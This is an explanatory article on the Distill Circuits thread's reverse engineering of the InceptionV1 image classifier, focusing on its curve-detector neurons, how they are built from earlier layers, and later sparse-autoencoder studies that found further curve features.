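# The Circuits thread on vision models and how it was received

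## InceptionV1, the Circuits thread and its three claims

The Circuits thread is a series of nine short articles on how one image classifier works. The online journal Distill published them between March 2020 and April 2021, and most of the authors worked at the AI company OpenAI. They set out to reverse engineer the classifier by studying its neurons and connections one by one, until they could say what each part computes and how the parts together recognise a dog or a car. Most work on interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, aimed at simple explanations of a whole network's behaviour. In *Zoom In*, the thread's opening essay, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) asked instead what researchers would find if they spent thousands of hours on single neurons and single weights.

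The classifier was InceptionV1. A team mostly from Google built it for the 2014 ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 classes. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu et al., 2014) described it under its other name, GoogLeNet. It set a new state of the art in the contest with a twelfth of the parameters of the 2012 winner. By 2020 it was an old model, but it suited the project because its roughly 10,000 neurons were few enough for a group to work through.

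### How the network is built

A digital image is a grid of pixels with three numbers each, for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer turns one such grid into another. Each neuron in the layer has a small patch of weights, for instance 3 by 3, for every channel of numbers coming in. The layer lays the patch over one position of the grid, multiplies each number by the matching weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and replaces the result with zero if it is negative. That last step is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. For neuron j at position p:

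`a_j(p) = max(0, b_j + Σ_i Σ_d w_ij(d) · a_i(p + d))`

Here i runs over the incoming channels, d runs over the offsets within the patch, and `b_j` is the constant. Activity of neuron i at offset d excites neuron j if the weight `w_ij(d)` is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative.

The layer applies the same patch of weights at every position, which produces a map of where in the image its pattern occurs. This map is called a channel, and the thread counts each channel as one neuron. The layer mixed3b therefore has 480 neurons, each with a value at 28 × 28 positions, for a total of 376,320 values per image. The per-layer parameter counts from Szegedy and colleagues add up to about 6.8 million for the whole network.

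A neuron's output at any one position depends on a region of the image called its receptive field. In the first layer this is a square 7 pixels wide. It grows with depth because each patch covers outputs that already depend on patches of the layer before, and because pooling steps between some layers keep only the largest value in each neighbourhood and halve the grid's width and height. The published patch sizes imply a receptive field 19 pixels wide at the third layer and at most 91 at mixed3b, in an image 224 pixels wide. From mixed4b on, it can cover the whole image.

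InceptionV1 starts with three ordinary convolutional layers, conv2d0 to conv2d2, followed by nine "Inception modules", mixed3a to mixed5b. Each module runs four branches on the same input and stacks their output channels. The branches are a 1×1 convolution, a 3×3 convolution, a 5×5 convolution, and a pooling step followed by a 1×1 convolution. In mixed3b, they produce 128, 192, 96 and 64 channels respectively, or 480 in total. To save computation, the 3×3 and 5×5 branches begin with a bottleneck, a 1×1 convolution that reduces the number of channels. In the 5×5 branch of mixed3b, it reduces 256 channels to 32.

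Bottlenecks are hard to read because they pack a lot of information into few channels. The Circuits researchers therefore usually multiplied a bottleneck's weights by those of the convolution after it and treated the product as a direct connection between the two wider layers. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) calls these products expanded weights. The calculation ignores a ReLU, and the paper concedes that it can mislead. If a neuron responds to either of two opposite patterns, the positive and negative contributions cancel, and a strong influence disappears from the product.

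The sizes in the table below come from Szegedy and colleagues. The examples for the first five layers come from *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which sorts all 1,056 neurons in those layers into families. The examples for the later layers come from an appendix to *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017).

| Layer | Positions | Neurons | Examples of what neurons respond to |
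|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 112 × 112 | 64 | Edges at one angle (Gabor filters), contrasts between two colours |
| conv2d1 | 56 × 56 | 64 | Edges, whatever their exact position |
| conv2d2 | 56 × 56 | 192 | Lines, corners, tiny curves, simple textures |
| mixed3a | 28 × 28 | 256 | Curves, small circles, triangles, absence of colour |
| mixed3b | 28 × 28 | 480 | Larger shapes such as spirals, object boundaries, parting fur |
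| mixed4a | 14 × 14 | 512 | Dog eyes, bookshelves, text |
| mixed4b | 14 × 14 | 512 | Billiard balls, trees, architecture |
| mixed4c | 14 × 14 | 512 | Wheels, palm trees, dogs on leashes |
| mixed4d | 14 × 14 | 528 | Dog snouts, snake heads, primates |
| mixed4e | 14 × 14 | 832 | Turtle shells, cat fur, sombreros |
| mixed5a | 7 × 7 | 832 | Candles, brass instruments, traffic lights |
| mixed5b | 7 × 7 | 1,024 | Few recognisable subjects |

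These neurons add up to 5,808. The thread's figure of about 10,000 presumably also includes the bottlenecks and the extra classifiers that Szegedy and colleagues attached to middle layers to help with training.

In the early layers, one can trace how each kind of neuron is built from the kinds below it. A Gabor filter in conv2d0 responds to an edge only at certain offsets and only when a particular side is dark. A neuron in conv2d1 has positive weights from several such filters at similar angles, including filters that are negatives of each other, so it responds wherever the edge lies and whichever side is darker. One neuron in mixed3a responds to patches without colour. Almost all of its large weights are negative and come from colour neurons, so it computes roughly NOT (colour 1 OR colour 2 OR ...). "An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1" acknowledges that the neurons were studied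 unevenly. A few got entire articles, many others got a few minutes, and some of the families were categories of convenience.

The researchers found the layers near the network's output harder to interpret, and the closest, mixed5b, the hardest. The 2017 appendix notes that by mixed4d some neurons already react to several unrelated things. It describes the mixed5b visualizations as mostly nonsensical collages and says the neurons there no longer seem to match meaningful ideas. After mixed5b, the network only averages each channel over its 49 positions and turns the averages into 1,000 class scores. Most of the thread's detailed evidence comes from layers much nearer the input.

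### Looking at a single neuron

Training sets a neuron's weights but doesn't label what the neuron does. Voss and colleagues compare this problem to reverse engineering a compiled program, where the weights are the machine instructions and the neurons are variables whose names are lost. The thread refers to a neuron by its layer and channel number, so 3b:379 is channel 379 of mixed3b. Because the number doesn't describe what the neuron does, the thread's diagrams usually show a picture instead.

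That picture is a feature visualization. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss and colleagues, 2021) explains the method. A program starts with an image of random noise, computes how the neuron's activity would change with each pixel, shifts all the pixels a little in the direction that raises that activity, and repeats. Whatever appears in the final image is there because it caused the neuron to respond more strongly. A variant produces several images at once and rewards them for differing from one another, so that if a second, unrelated pattern also triggers the neuron, one of the images may show it.

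An image made this way is extreme, often strange, and need not resemble the images the network normally processes. (Later experiments tested how well such images help people predict a neuron's behaviour.) The Circuits thread therefore paired feature visualizations with dataset examples, which are real photographs, usually from the ImageNet training set, that either activate the neuron most strongly or sample its whole range of activity. These show what the neuron responds to in ordinary images, but the features they share may be coincidental. Olah (2020) gave the example of neuron 4b:409 in a conference talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*. Its dataset examples are dog heads, but it is unclear from the photographs alone whether the neuron detects dog heads, only snouts, or a kind of fur that grows on heads. The feature visualization showed snout, eyes and fur in one overall arrangement,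 which favours the dog-head interpretation.

### The vocabulary and the three claims

*Zoom In* defined the terms that the rest of the thread uses. A feature is a quantity the network computes from its input, such as how strongly an image patch resembles a curve at a certain angle. Mathematically, it is a direction, a weighted combination of the neurons in one layer. If the neurons' activities at some position form the vector a, the feature along direction v has the value v · a = Σ v_i a_i. The simplest direction is a single neuron, with weight one on itself and zero on the rest, and most features in the thread are single neurons. A circuit is a set of features and the weights connecting them in the original network. Most circuits in the thread are small, often with fewer than a dozen features.

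Two further terms name a difficulty. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things; 4e:55, for instance, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues traced such neurons to superposition, in which a network spreads one feature over many neurons that also serve other features, and so stores more features than it has neurons. Geometry leaves room for this. A space of n dimensions has only n directions at exact right angles to one another, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with n. (Gorton (2024) later went back to InceptionV1's early layers with sparse autoencoders, a tool for pulling such mixtures apart.)

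In these terms the essay made three claims about neural networks:

1. "Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks." They correspond to directions, and researchers can rigorously study and understand them.
2. Weights connect features to form circuits, and researchers can rigorously study and understand these too.
3. "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks."

In their claim about features, Olah and colleagues held that the typical neuron, or in some cases another direction, is understandable, but not that every neuron is. They called polysemantic neurons a major challenge to their programme. The claim about circuits depends on the claim about features, because a researcher cannot interpret a weight between two neurons without knowing what both neurons mean. The claim about circuits can be tested by checking whether someone who understands a circuit can predict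 what will change when they edit its weights.

Universality, the claim that features and circuits recur across models, had the least support of the three. "Zoom In" described its evidence for the claim as anecdotal, but held that research on circuits could continue without it. If universality held in the strongest sense, researchers could draw up something like a periodic table of visual features and reuse it from model to model. If it were mostly false, they would have to focus on a few models of particular importance to society and hope that these stopped changing every year.

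Olah and colleagues called their three claims "deliberately speculative". They saw value in stating a strong version of a belief even if it might prove false, and their precedent was the biologist Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. Schwann held that the cell is the unit of structure, physiology and organisation in living things; that it is both a distinct entity and a building block of organisms; and that cells form freely, much as crystals do. Biologists kept the first two claims, but the third was, in the essay's words, "horribly wrong". Olah and colleagues did not say which of their own claims they thought most likely to prove false.

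"Zoom In" presents its three claims both as empirical statements about networks and as advice on how it is useful to think about them. Even if curve detectors are real, some other unit of analysis might explain a network better, which would undermine the advice but not the observation.

The essay acknowledges that parts of this were not new. Standard accounts of deep learning had long said that networks build a hierarchy of meaningful features, and several papers had reported individual neurons that seemed to track recognisable things. Other papers, published between 2017 and 2019, disputed how much such neurons mattered. Universality had also been proposed before, under the name "convergent learning", after researchers found highly correlated neurons in separately trained networks. The work on circuits was the newest part. Researchers often printed the first layer's weights, which make sense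 as pictures because they connect directly to colours, but seldom looked at the weights further in. Voss and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody before the project had mapped weights between hidden layers to meaningful algorithms.

### The articles and the people behind them

Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata, Ludwig Schubert, Gabriel Goh, Michael Petrov and Shan Carter opened the thread with *Zoom In* on 10 March 2020. The same six wrote the survey of early vision and *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020), a study of ten neurons in mixed3b. Chelsea Voss joined as an author on *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), published on 8 December, which described neurons that are rotated, resized or mirrored copies of one another. Three articles then appeared within nine days: *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, led by Schubert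 and Voss, on 27 January 2021; *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) on 30 January; and *Visualizing Weights*, led by Voss, on 4 February. The thread's last two articles dealt with larger structures. *Branch Specialization* (Voss, Goh and colleagues, 2021), published on 5 April, examined how neurons become sorted among a layer's parallel branches. *Weight Banding*, by Petrov and colleagues, followed later that month and described horizontal stripes in the final layer's weights. Distill (2021) announced its hiatus on 2 July, and the follow-up work on language models appeared on a separate website, Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*.

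Distill planned the thread as a publishing experiment, with early-stage results, open discussion and critical commentary from experts in neighbouring fields. Anyone could join the discussion in a channel on the journal's Slack. The channel had more than 300 members when *Curve Detectors* came out in mid-2020 and more than 600 by the end of January 2021, although Olah counted only about 20 active participants in 2020. The expert commentary does not seem to have appeared, at least in the thread itself, since all nine participants listed in its citation wrote articles for it.

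Olah began trying to explain neurons through their weights in 2018, and the survey of early vision grew out of his project to spend at least a little time on every neuron in InceptionV1. In his 2020 talk he estimated that the group understood about 3,000 of the roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, with about 80 per cent coverage in the early layers. He said that nobody yet fully understood any non-trivial network, and suggested InceptionV1 as the obvious one to try. The group started with the early layers because they have fewer neurons and their circuits are only a few layers deep, so a researcher can trace a neuron such as 3b:379 back to the pixels.

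## What the ten curve detectors respond to

Neuron 3b:379 responds to curves at one orientation, and nine other neurons in mixed3b respond to curves at other orientations. Cammarata and colleagues expected to study these ten neurons for a week but spent months on them. They chose curves because interpretability researchers disagreed about whether networks contain meaningful features. Most accepted that a network's first convolutional layer often learns edge detectors, and a curve is only modestly more complex than an edge. Curves are also easy to draw with a program, so an experimenter can vary one property at a time. InceptionV1 learns only from class labels, such as the breed of a dog, so any curve detectors in it must have formed as a by-product.

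A straight line looks the same after half a turn, but an arch-shaped curve becomes bowl-shaped, so curve orientations span the full 360 degrees.

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata and colleagues wanted to establish four separate claims about these neurons. They wanted to go beyond showing that the image contains a curve when one of the neurons responds strongly, which is fairly easy. Causality means that the curve itself triggers the neuron, rather than something that tends to appear alongside curves. Generality means that the neuron responds to curves of many sizes, colours and textures. Purity means that it has no second function, such as responding to an unrelated object. The family claim is that the ten neurons together cover all orientations.

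### Optimized images and photographs

The first evidence for causality comes from feature visualization. An image optimized to activate a neuron has no reason to include something that merely accompanies curves in photographs. The images always showed curves, even when they were also optimized for variety. The two sides of each curve had bright, opposite hues, which suggests that the neurons respond more strongly when the colour changes at the boundary. The consistent curves are also evidence for purity, because a neuron that responded about equally to curves and cat faces would probably have produced some images of each.

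But the method only finds what drives a neuron to an extreme. It might miss a second, unrelated kind of image that the neuron responds to weakly. Cammarata and colleagues therefore used photographs to measure how 3b:379 behaves over its whole range. They limited this part to one neuron because they had to do some of the work by hand, but they expected the main points to hold for the other nine.

"Curve Detectors" examined the value of neuron 3b:379 before the ReLU, which shows how close the neuron was to responding when it was silent. The average was about −200, and the value was positive in only 11 per cent of cases. The positive values followed a roughly exponential distribution, so each equal increase in activity was rarer by about the same factor, and very strong responses were very rare.

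The authors then sampled images at random from different parts of this range. The images with the strongest responses contained curves like the one in the feature visualization. Weak positive responses came from imperfect curves, such as ones that were too flat or slightly rotated. Images with responses around zero mostly contained straight lines or no arcs, though some had curves about 45 degrees off. The most negative responses came from curves that were even further off, so the neuron's value is lower for a curve facing the wrong way than for an image with no curve.

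Many of the images that 3b:379 responded to most strongly were of clocks, so it seemed possible that it was a clock detector. Cammarata and colleagues checked this by multiplying the activity of each neuron in mixed3a by its weight to 3b:379, which gives that neuron's contribution to the response. They then used feature visualization to turn the contributions into an image showing which parts of the photograph mattered. The images showed that the curves were responsible. The calculation is approximate because, like expanded weights, it ignores the bottleneck's ReLU.

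Next, Cammarata labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing how the neuron had responded to them. The sample contained a fixed number of images from each activation bin, 100 units wide, so that the rare strong responses were well represented. He used four labels:

- **Curve:** a curve at about the right orientation that crosses most of the image.
- **Imperfect curve:** a similar curve with a significant defect, such as an angle that interrupts the arc.
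- **Unrelated:** no curve.
- **Opposing curve:** a curve more than 45 degrees away from the neuron's orientation.

Cammarata's labels separated cleanly by activation, with curves at the top of the range. But 3b:379 also responded to many images that he had labelled unrelated. Contribution images revealed subtle curves in many of these that he had missed. He had found such curves hard to judge because he began to see afterimages after looking at hundreds of similar images. "Curve Detectors" concludes that 3b:379 seemed to be a "superhuman curve detector" in these cases.

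This is weaker evidence than the agreement between labels and activations. Many of the mixed3a neurons that excite 3b:379 respond to lines and curves themselves, so an image generated from their contributions will tend to look curved whenever 3b:379 responds, even when a person would see no curve in the photograph. The labels also all came from Cammarata, an author who knew the hypothesis. A second labeller would have shown how much of the mismatch between the labels and the neuron's activations was due to Cammarata's judgement.

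### Why rare strong responses still matter

Sampling evenly across activation bins makes 3b:379 look more selective than it is in ordinary use. On a plot of how often each level of activity occurs, the strong responses are too rare to see. Most images labelled as curves even appear to fall where the neuron responds weakly or not at all, because that range contains so many images that the small fraction showing curves outnumbers all the strong responses. A few labelling mistakes in this range have the same effect, so Cammarata and colleagues didn't report what proportion of all curves the neuron detects.

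They argued that frequency is the wrong measure, because a response of 5 and a response of 500 do not affect the next layer equally. They instead weighted each level of activity by its size:

`contribution(x) = x · p(x)`

Here p(x) is how often activity level x occurs. The contributions of all levels add up to the neuron's average output, or expected value, so the measure shows how much of that output comes from each level.

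For example, suppose a neuron is shown 1,000 image patches and, like 3b:379, responds to 11 per cent of them.

| Activity | Number of patches | Total activity | Share of the neuron's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 890 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 40% |
| 150 | 10 | 1,500 | 60% |

The ten patches that produce strong responses make up 1 per cent of the patches and account for 60 per cent of the neuron's output. If all ten contain curves and a labeller marks the 100 patches with weak responses as unrelated, curves account for 60 per cent of the output under that labelling. If 20 of those 100 actually contain faint curves, the correct figure is 1,700 out of 2,500, or 68 per cent.

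For 3b:379, curves and imperfect curves together came to 55 per cent. This is lower than the clean separation of the labels might suggest, partly because the positive responses roughly follow an exponential distribution. If they followed it exactly, half the neuron's output would come from responses smaller than about 1.7 times the average positive response. Faint curves are hard to recognise in that range, so a large part of the total depends on how someone labels them.

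Cammarata and colleagues attributed the remaining 45 per cent to labelling errors and to noisy images that activated the neuron by mistake. They also called the measure conservative, since strong responses may matter even more than their size suggests. Where the network keeps only the largest value in a neighbourhood, for example, weak responses next to a strong one have no effect. Both points are reasonable, but the experiment could not exclude a weak second function within that 45 per cent. The case for purity depends more on the absence of any other kind of image in the feature visualizations and on the neuron's weights, which *Curve Circuits* examines.

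### Rotated photographs and drawn curves

"Curve Detectors" tests how the neurons depend on orientation by rotating photographs and plotting the responses of all ten together. Each neuron's response rises and falls smoothly around its preferred angle, and as one neuron stops responding, another starts. This joint tuning curve is good evidence that the neurons detect rotated versions of the same thing.

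Photographs don't come with measurements of the curves in them, so Cammarata and colleagues also drew their own curves, a method borrowed from research on animal vision. They varied the orientation and curvature of the arcs and plotted the response to each combination as a heatmap. The arcs that produced the strongest responses matched the feature visualization and drove the neurons up to 24 standard deviations above their average on the dataset. Because these neurons usually stay silent and have a long tail of strong responses, that number is less extreme than it would be for a bell-shaped distribution, but it still means that a plain drawing excited the neuron far more than a typical photograph did.

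The strong responses formed a triangle on the heatmap. Tightly bent arcs activated the neurons over a wide range of orientations, and nearly straight ones only over a narrow range, because an arc that bends further contains more orientations. A full circle contains all of them. The neurons responded across a wide range of radii, and filling the shape or changing its colour made little difference. These results are the strongest evidence that the neurons respond to curves in general.

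The same heatmaps also showed thin streaks through the triangles, where a barely visible change in orientation or curvature moved the response by several standard deviations. The researchers called the detectors "fragile and non-robust" and found the same problem in other neuron families, as early as the edge detectors of conv2d1. They had varied only the orientation and curvature of the drawings, and they expected that changing individual pixels freely could produce worse cases. A curve detector tolerates a new colour or texture, but it can respond quite differently to two curves that look the same to a person.

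The neurons also responded partially to straight edges at certain angles, which might mean they detect any shape with a suitable slope. "Curve Detectors" tested this with drawings of angles, each made of two straight lines that meet at a corner. A neuron responded when either line followed the direction of its preferred curve, and most strongly when the whole corner came closest to that curve. Rounding the corners step by step increased the peak response each time. The paper concludes that straight edges and corners are imperfect matches for a curve, and that responding to them is a natural result of how the network detects curves. On that reading, these responses don't count against purity. Someone who wanted a curve detector to respond only to curves would disagree, though the experiment does show which shape the neurons respond to most.

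### Combing, gaps and the rim of a cup

The feature visualizations unexpectedly showed small lines at right angles to the curve, on both sides, like the teeth of a comb. Cammarata and colleagues called this "combing" and could not explain it. One possible explanation is that curves in photographs often have such lines, such as the spokes of a wheel or the marks around a clock face. The lines might also help with detecting fur, or make the curve stand out more from its surroundings. Or combing may have no use and be a side effect of an easy way to build a curve detector, since perpendicular lines inhibit the edge detectors in an earlier layer. The researchers didn't favour any of these explanations. They also built a prototype that traces curves in photographs from the neurons' activity, and combing added unwanted perpendicular lines to the traces. They thought that editing the weights might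 remove these lines.

The Circuits researchers introduced the radial tuning curve to compare whole families of detectors. The angle around a circle represents the orientation of a drawn curve, and the distance from the centre represents how strongly a detector responds, so each detector appears as a petal. Later researchers adopted the plot, and *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) includes one for curve features in a different kind of network.

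InceptionV1 has curve neurons in four successive layers. Those in conv2d2 and mixed3a also respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way. These responses, called echoes, are gone in mixed3b. But the plot for mixed3b shows two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom, where none of the ten neurons responds well. These gaps fit poorly with the claim that the family covers all orientations. The authors explain them partly by pointing to "double curve detectors", other neurons in the layer that respond to curves at two quite different orientations and help to fill the gaps. But relying on these neurons to complete the family departs somewhat from the account of ten neurons with one function each.

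In the next layer, mixed4a, it is hard to say what counts as a curve detector. Neuron 4a:406 looked like a detector for upward-facing curves, but it also responded at two other angles. Photographs suggested that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, so "Curve Detectors" concludes that it is better described as a detector for a tilted circle in three dimensions. The paper uses this neuron as an example of how interpretation can be subjective, because the network passes from abstract shapes to objects in mixed4a and the researcher has to choose between the two descriptions.

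### Curve detectors that no single neuron represents

The gaps made a good test case for superposition. If the network spreads some curve features over several neurons, then the missing orientations may have detectors after all, in the form of directions. Four years later, Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, looked for them with sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder of this kind rewrites the activity x of a layer as

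`x ≈ b + Σ_i f_i(x) d_i`

where b is a constant vector, each `d_i` is a learned direction, and `f_i(x)`, which is never negative, is how strongly feature i is present. Training reduces the error of this reconstruction while penalising the total strength of the active features, weighted by a number λ. A higher λ leaves fewer or weaker features active. The autoencoder can have many more features than the layer has neurons, so each of them is free to specialise.

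Gorton trained the autoencoders on activity from ten positions in each ImageNet image, about 5 billion samples over roughly 500 passes. Most positions, such as plain backgrounds, produce little activity, so she sampled positions with strong activity more often. To save computation, the autoencoder for mixed3b covered only the 5×5 branch, where curve detectors are concentrated. It had eight features per neuron, or about 768 for the branch's 96 neurons, with λ set to 3.5 × 10⁻⁶. The autoencoder for mixed3a covered the 3×3 branch and used the same settings. The autoencoders for the three earlier layers had two to four features per neuron. Gorton also found that a widely available copy of InceptionV1 had an altered normalisation step that significantly changed the model's behaviour. She corrected it so that her results would apply to the network the Circuits thread had studied.

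She then repeated the experiment with drawn curves. Some features closely matched the known curve neurons. Others responded to orientations in the gaps between those neurons, where no single neuron responded, and their radial tuning curves had the same petal shape. Cammarata and colleagues could not have found these new detectors by going through neurons one at a time, because each one exists only as a combination of several neurons.

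Gorton also examined a double curve detector, 3b:359. The three features with the largest weights on it were two ordinary curve detectors at different orientations and, unexpectedly, another double curve detector. The network could have been representing this double feature, or the autoencoder could have failed to separate two features. Gorton trained two more autoencoders with higher values of λ. As λ increased, the maximum activity of the double feature fell and that of the two single ones rose. This suggests that most of the double feature was an artefact and that 3b:359 mixes two curve detectors. However, a higher λ favours simpler descriptions, so the result doesn't prove that the network uses the simpler one. Other neurons also split into separate features. For example, 3b:376, which responds to boundaries, especially those with fur on one side, split into a general boundary detector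 and one specific to fur.

Gorton presented the work at a 2024 workshop on interpretability and described it as a very early report. It consists of examples that she expected to be typical, though she did not try to show this systematically. She gave no count of the curve features and no measurement of how much of the gaps they close.

In an appendix she added later, she also revised one of her assumptions. She had expected each feature to stay within the branch with the most suitable patch size. When she trained an autoencoder on all of mixed3b at once, no feature lay entirely in the 5×5 branch. The most concentrated ones had about 80 per cent of their positive weight there, and curve detectors were prominent among them. The features she had reported remain valid, but an autoencoder trained on one branch will miss features spread over several, so even her enlarged family may be incomplete.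 Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, studied the 5×5 branches of mixed4a to mixed4e and reported that these specialise as well.

The network does represent curves at orientations that the ten neurons cover poorly, so the family claim's idea that curve detection spans the full circle of orientations looks stronger than it did in 2020. But the ten neurons were only the members of the family that happened to line up with single neurons, and a neuron-by-neuron search could find no others. The claims about causality and generality are less affected, because those experiments measured how particular neurons respond, and finding new features doesn't change the measurements.

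### Separate detectors or one continuous shape

If curve detectors can be combinations of neurons, it is no longer obvious how many there are. In another 2024 paper, *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, Gorton trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder to predict, from mixed3b's activity for one image, its activity for 32 versions of that image (16 rotations and their mirror images). Each learned feature has 32 parts, one for each version, and comparing them shows which rotations leave the feature unchanged. Features for curves matched themselves only after a full turn, and a feature for lines did so after half a turn, as the geometry of each shape requires. When Gorton grouped features that matched under some rotation or reflection, the groups largely agreed with the families the Circuits researchers had defined by hand. The curve family is therefore more than a convenient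 category, although a method built around rotation will favour families of rotated copies.

More recently, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, including Cammarata, questioned the division into separate detectors in *Structuring Sparsity* (2026). They replaced the single directions of a sparse autoencoder with blocks of directions that switch on and off together. A block can represent a range of related patterns. Its overall strength shows that the pattern is present, and the position inside it shows which version. When they drew curves at every orientation, one block of 16 directions stayed active throughout. They concluded that the original neurons and Gorton's features are both fragments of a single continuous loop, along which position corresponds to the curve's orientation.

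As a curve turns through an angle θ, the block's output moves along this loop and comes back to where it started. Fel and colleagues split the movement into waves that repeat once, twice, three times or more per turn:

`m(θ) = Σ_ω (c_ω cos ωθ + s_ω sin ωθ)`

The vectors `c_ω` and `s_ω` give the size and direction of each wave, and any constant part is left out. The wave with ω = 1, which distinguishes all orientations, accounted for 59 per cent of the variance. The one with ω = 2, which is the same for a curve and its opposite, accounted for 18 per cent, and the one with ω = 3 for 12 per cent. Enough waves can reproduce any loop, even one made of noise, so the researchers compared the result with an artificial signal containing only the first wave and an equal amount of leftover noise. In that signal, each higher wave accounted for about 0.06 per cent, so noise can't explain the 18 and 12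 per cent.

In an accompanying article, *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun wrote that the responses of some curve-related neurons repeat every 180 degrees because these neurons simply read off the second wave. The symmetry is consistent with this explanation, but confirming it would require tracing the weights into those neurons.

The higher waves don't show that the separate detectors are an illusion, either. A ring of neurons with bump-shaped responses also produces higher waves, unless every bump is a perfect cosine. The comparison with noise doesn't test for this. For a smooth ring, "ten overlapping detectors" and "one loop with several waves" can describe the same activity. The loop has the advantage of covering every orientation without gaps, using only one unit.

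The number of detectors a sparse autoencoder finds along such a loop depends partly on the autoencoder. In experiments on artificial shapes, the AI company Goodfire, where the work on blocks was done, varied how many directions an autoencoder used for each reconstruction. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* reports that the autoencoder sometimes gave each small stretch of a shape its own feature and sometimes covered the whole shape with a few shared ones. With real networks, the result was in between. Gorton's additional curve detectors are therefore good evidence that mixed3b represents the missing orientations, but their number is weak evidence of how many parts the network itself uses. The network applies its ReLU to each neuron separately, not to the features or the loop, so whatever mixed3b encodes about curves reaches the next layer through individual neurons like these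 ten.

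## How the curve circuit works, and its reconstruction by hand

The tests of the ten curve detectors compared images with responses but did not show how the network computes those responses. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Olah and their co-authors addressed this question by tracing the detectors back through the trained weights to the first layer. They also built a second network, with weights set by hand, that responds to curves in much the same way.

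### Reading a weight

The weights from one neuron to another in the next layer form a small grid of numbers, 5 by 5 for the curve detectors in mixed3b. *Visualizing Weights* recommends placing feature visualizations of the two neurons next to the grid to help interpret it. If the input neuron detects small curves and the output neuron detects larger ones, a positive number at some offset means that a small curve there counts as evidence for the larger curve.

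The curve detectors sit behind the bottleneck that reduces 256 channels to 32, so the researchers read expanded weights. Let `u_ik` be the weight from input i to bottleneck channel k, and `v_kj(d)` the weight from channel k to curve detector j at offset d. The expanded weight is

`w_ij(d) = Σ_k u_ik · v_kj(d)`

which adds up all 32 routes from i to j. In practice, the researchers replace each nonlinear step with the closest linear one and compute how the output changes with the input. This also works across several layers. For example, neuron 3b:208 gets its strongest inputs from mixed3a neurons that respond to colour on one side and black and white on the other. Expanding the weights one layer further back shows what these inputs do together, which is to detect a lack of colour at the centre.

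The formula leaves out the bottleneck's ReLU, so it can miss a strong dependence between neurons. Suppose one intermediate neuron computes max(0, x), another computes max(0, −x), and an output neuron adds them. The output is |x|, which depends strongly on x. Without the ReLUs, the sum is x − x = 0, so the expanded weight is zero. Voss and colleagues found this problem in the boundary detector 3b:345, which responds to a change between fine and coarse detail in either direction. For such neurons, they suggested measuring the largest effect one neuron can have on another, or its effect for a particular image.

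The expanded weights of the curve detectors form clean, curved patterns, which would be surprising if the missing ReLU had scrambled them. But these patterns don't show how large the error is. Each neuron in this branch also has 256 × 25 = 6,400 expanded weights. The researchers generally looked at the largest and did not know how much the many small weights contribute.

### From edges to curves

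The circuit begins with the first layer's Gabor filters, which detect edges. These combine into line-like edge detectors called proto-lines, which combine into detectors for lines and early curves. The layer mixed3b then combines lines and early curves into the ten full curve detectors. The Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah's weekly digest of AI alignment research, gives this sequence in its summary of "Curve Circuits".

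At each step, detectors for a smaller shape follow the same rule and have positive weights along the tangent of the larger shape they help to build. The tangent is the direction of a curve at a given point. At the top of an arch the tangent is horizontal, so detectors for horizontal lines excite the arch detector from there. On the left side the tangent slopes upwards to the right, so the excitation comes from detectors for lines with that slope.

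Early curve detectors follow the rule too. *Zoom In* showed that an early curve detector excites a full curve detector of similar orientation at every point along the curve. If the two orientations differ slightly, the positive weights are often stronger on the side where the early curve fits better. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the curve.

These weights explain several responses in the earlier experiments. A curve facing the wrong way pushed 3b:379 further below zero than an image with no curve did, as expected if opposing curves inhibit it. This inhibition may also explain why the weak responses to opposite curves in conv2d2 and mixed3a are gone in mixed3b. The partial responses to edges and angles in *Curve Detectors* occur because a straight edge lies along the tangent for part of the curve, and so provides some of the evidence for a curve.

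Colour information reaches the curve detectors through the line detectors. Colour contrast neurons respond to one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other. A horizontal line detector has positive weights from horizontal contrasts of all hues and negative weights from vertical ones, so it responds more strongly when the colour changes across the line. This probably contributes to the bright, opposite hues in the curve detectors' feature visualizations.

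### An example with invented weights

Take a full detector for arches with only two inputs: an early detector for small arches and an early detector for small bowls, which are arches turned upside down. The two grids of weights might look like this:

```
Early arch detector        Early bowl detector
 0   0   0   0   0          0   0   0   0   0
 0   2   3   2   0          0  -2  -3  -2   0
 2   0   0   0   2         -2   0   0   0  -2
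 0   0   0   0   0          0   0   0   0   0
 0   0   0   0   0          0   0   0   0   0
```

The positive and negative weights trace the same arch. Setting the detector's constant to −20 keeps weak evidence from activating it.

The first image contains a matching arch. The early arch detector has activity 8, 10 and 8 at the three middle positions of the second row and 4 at each end of the third row, while the early bowl detector has zero activity. The second image contains a bowl whose lowest part lies in the second row. The early bowl detector has activity 8, 10 and 8 at the three middle positions of that row and 4 at each end of the first row, where the weights are zero. The early arch detector has zero activity.

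| Image | Weights times activities | After adding −20 | Output after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching arch | 16 + 30 + 16 + 8 + 8 = 78 | 58 | 58 |
| Opposing bowl | −16 − 30 − 16 = −62 | −82 | 0 |
| No curve | 0 | −20 | 0 |

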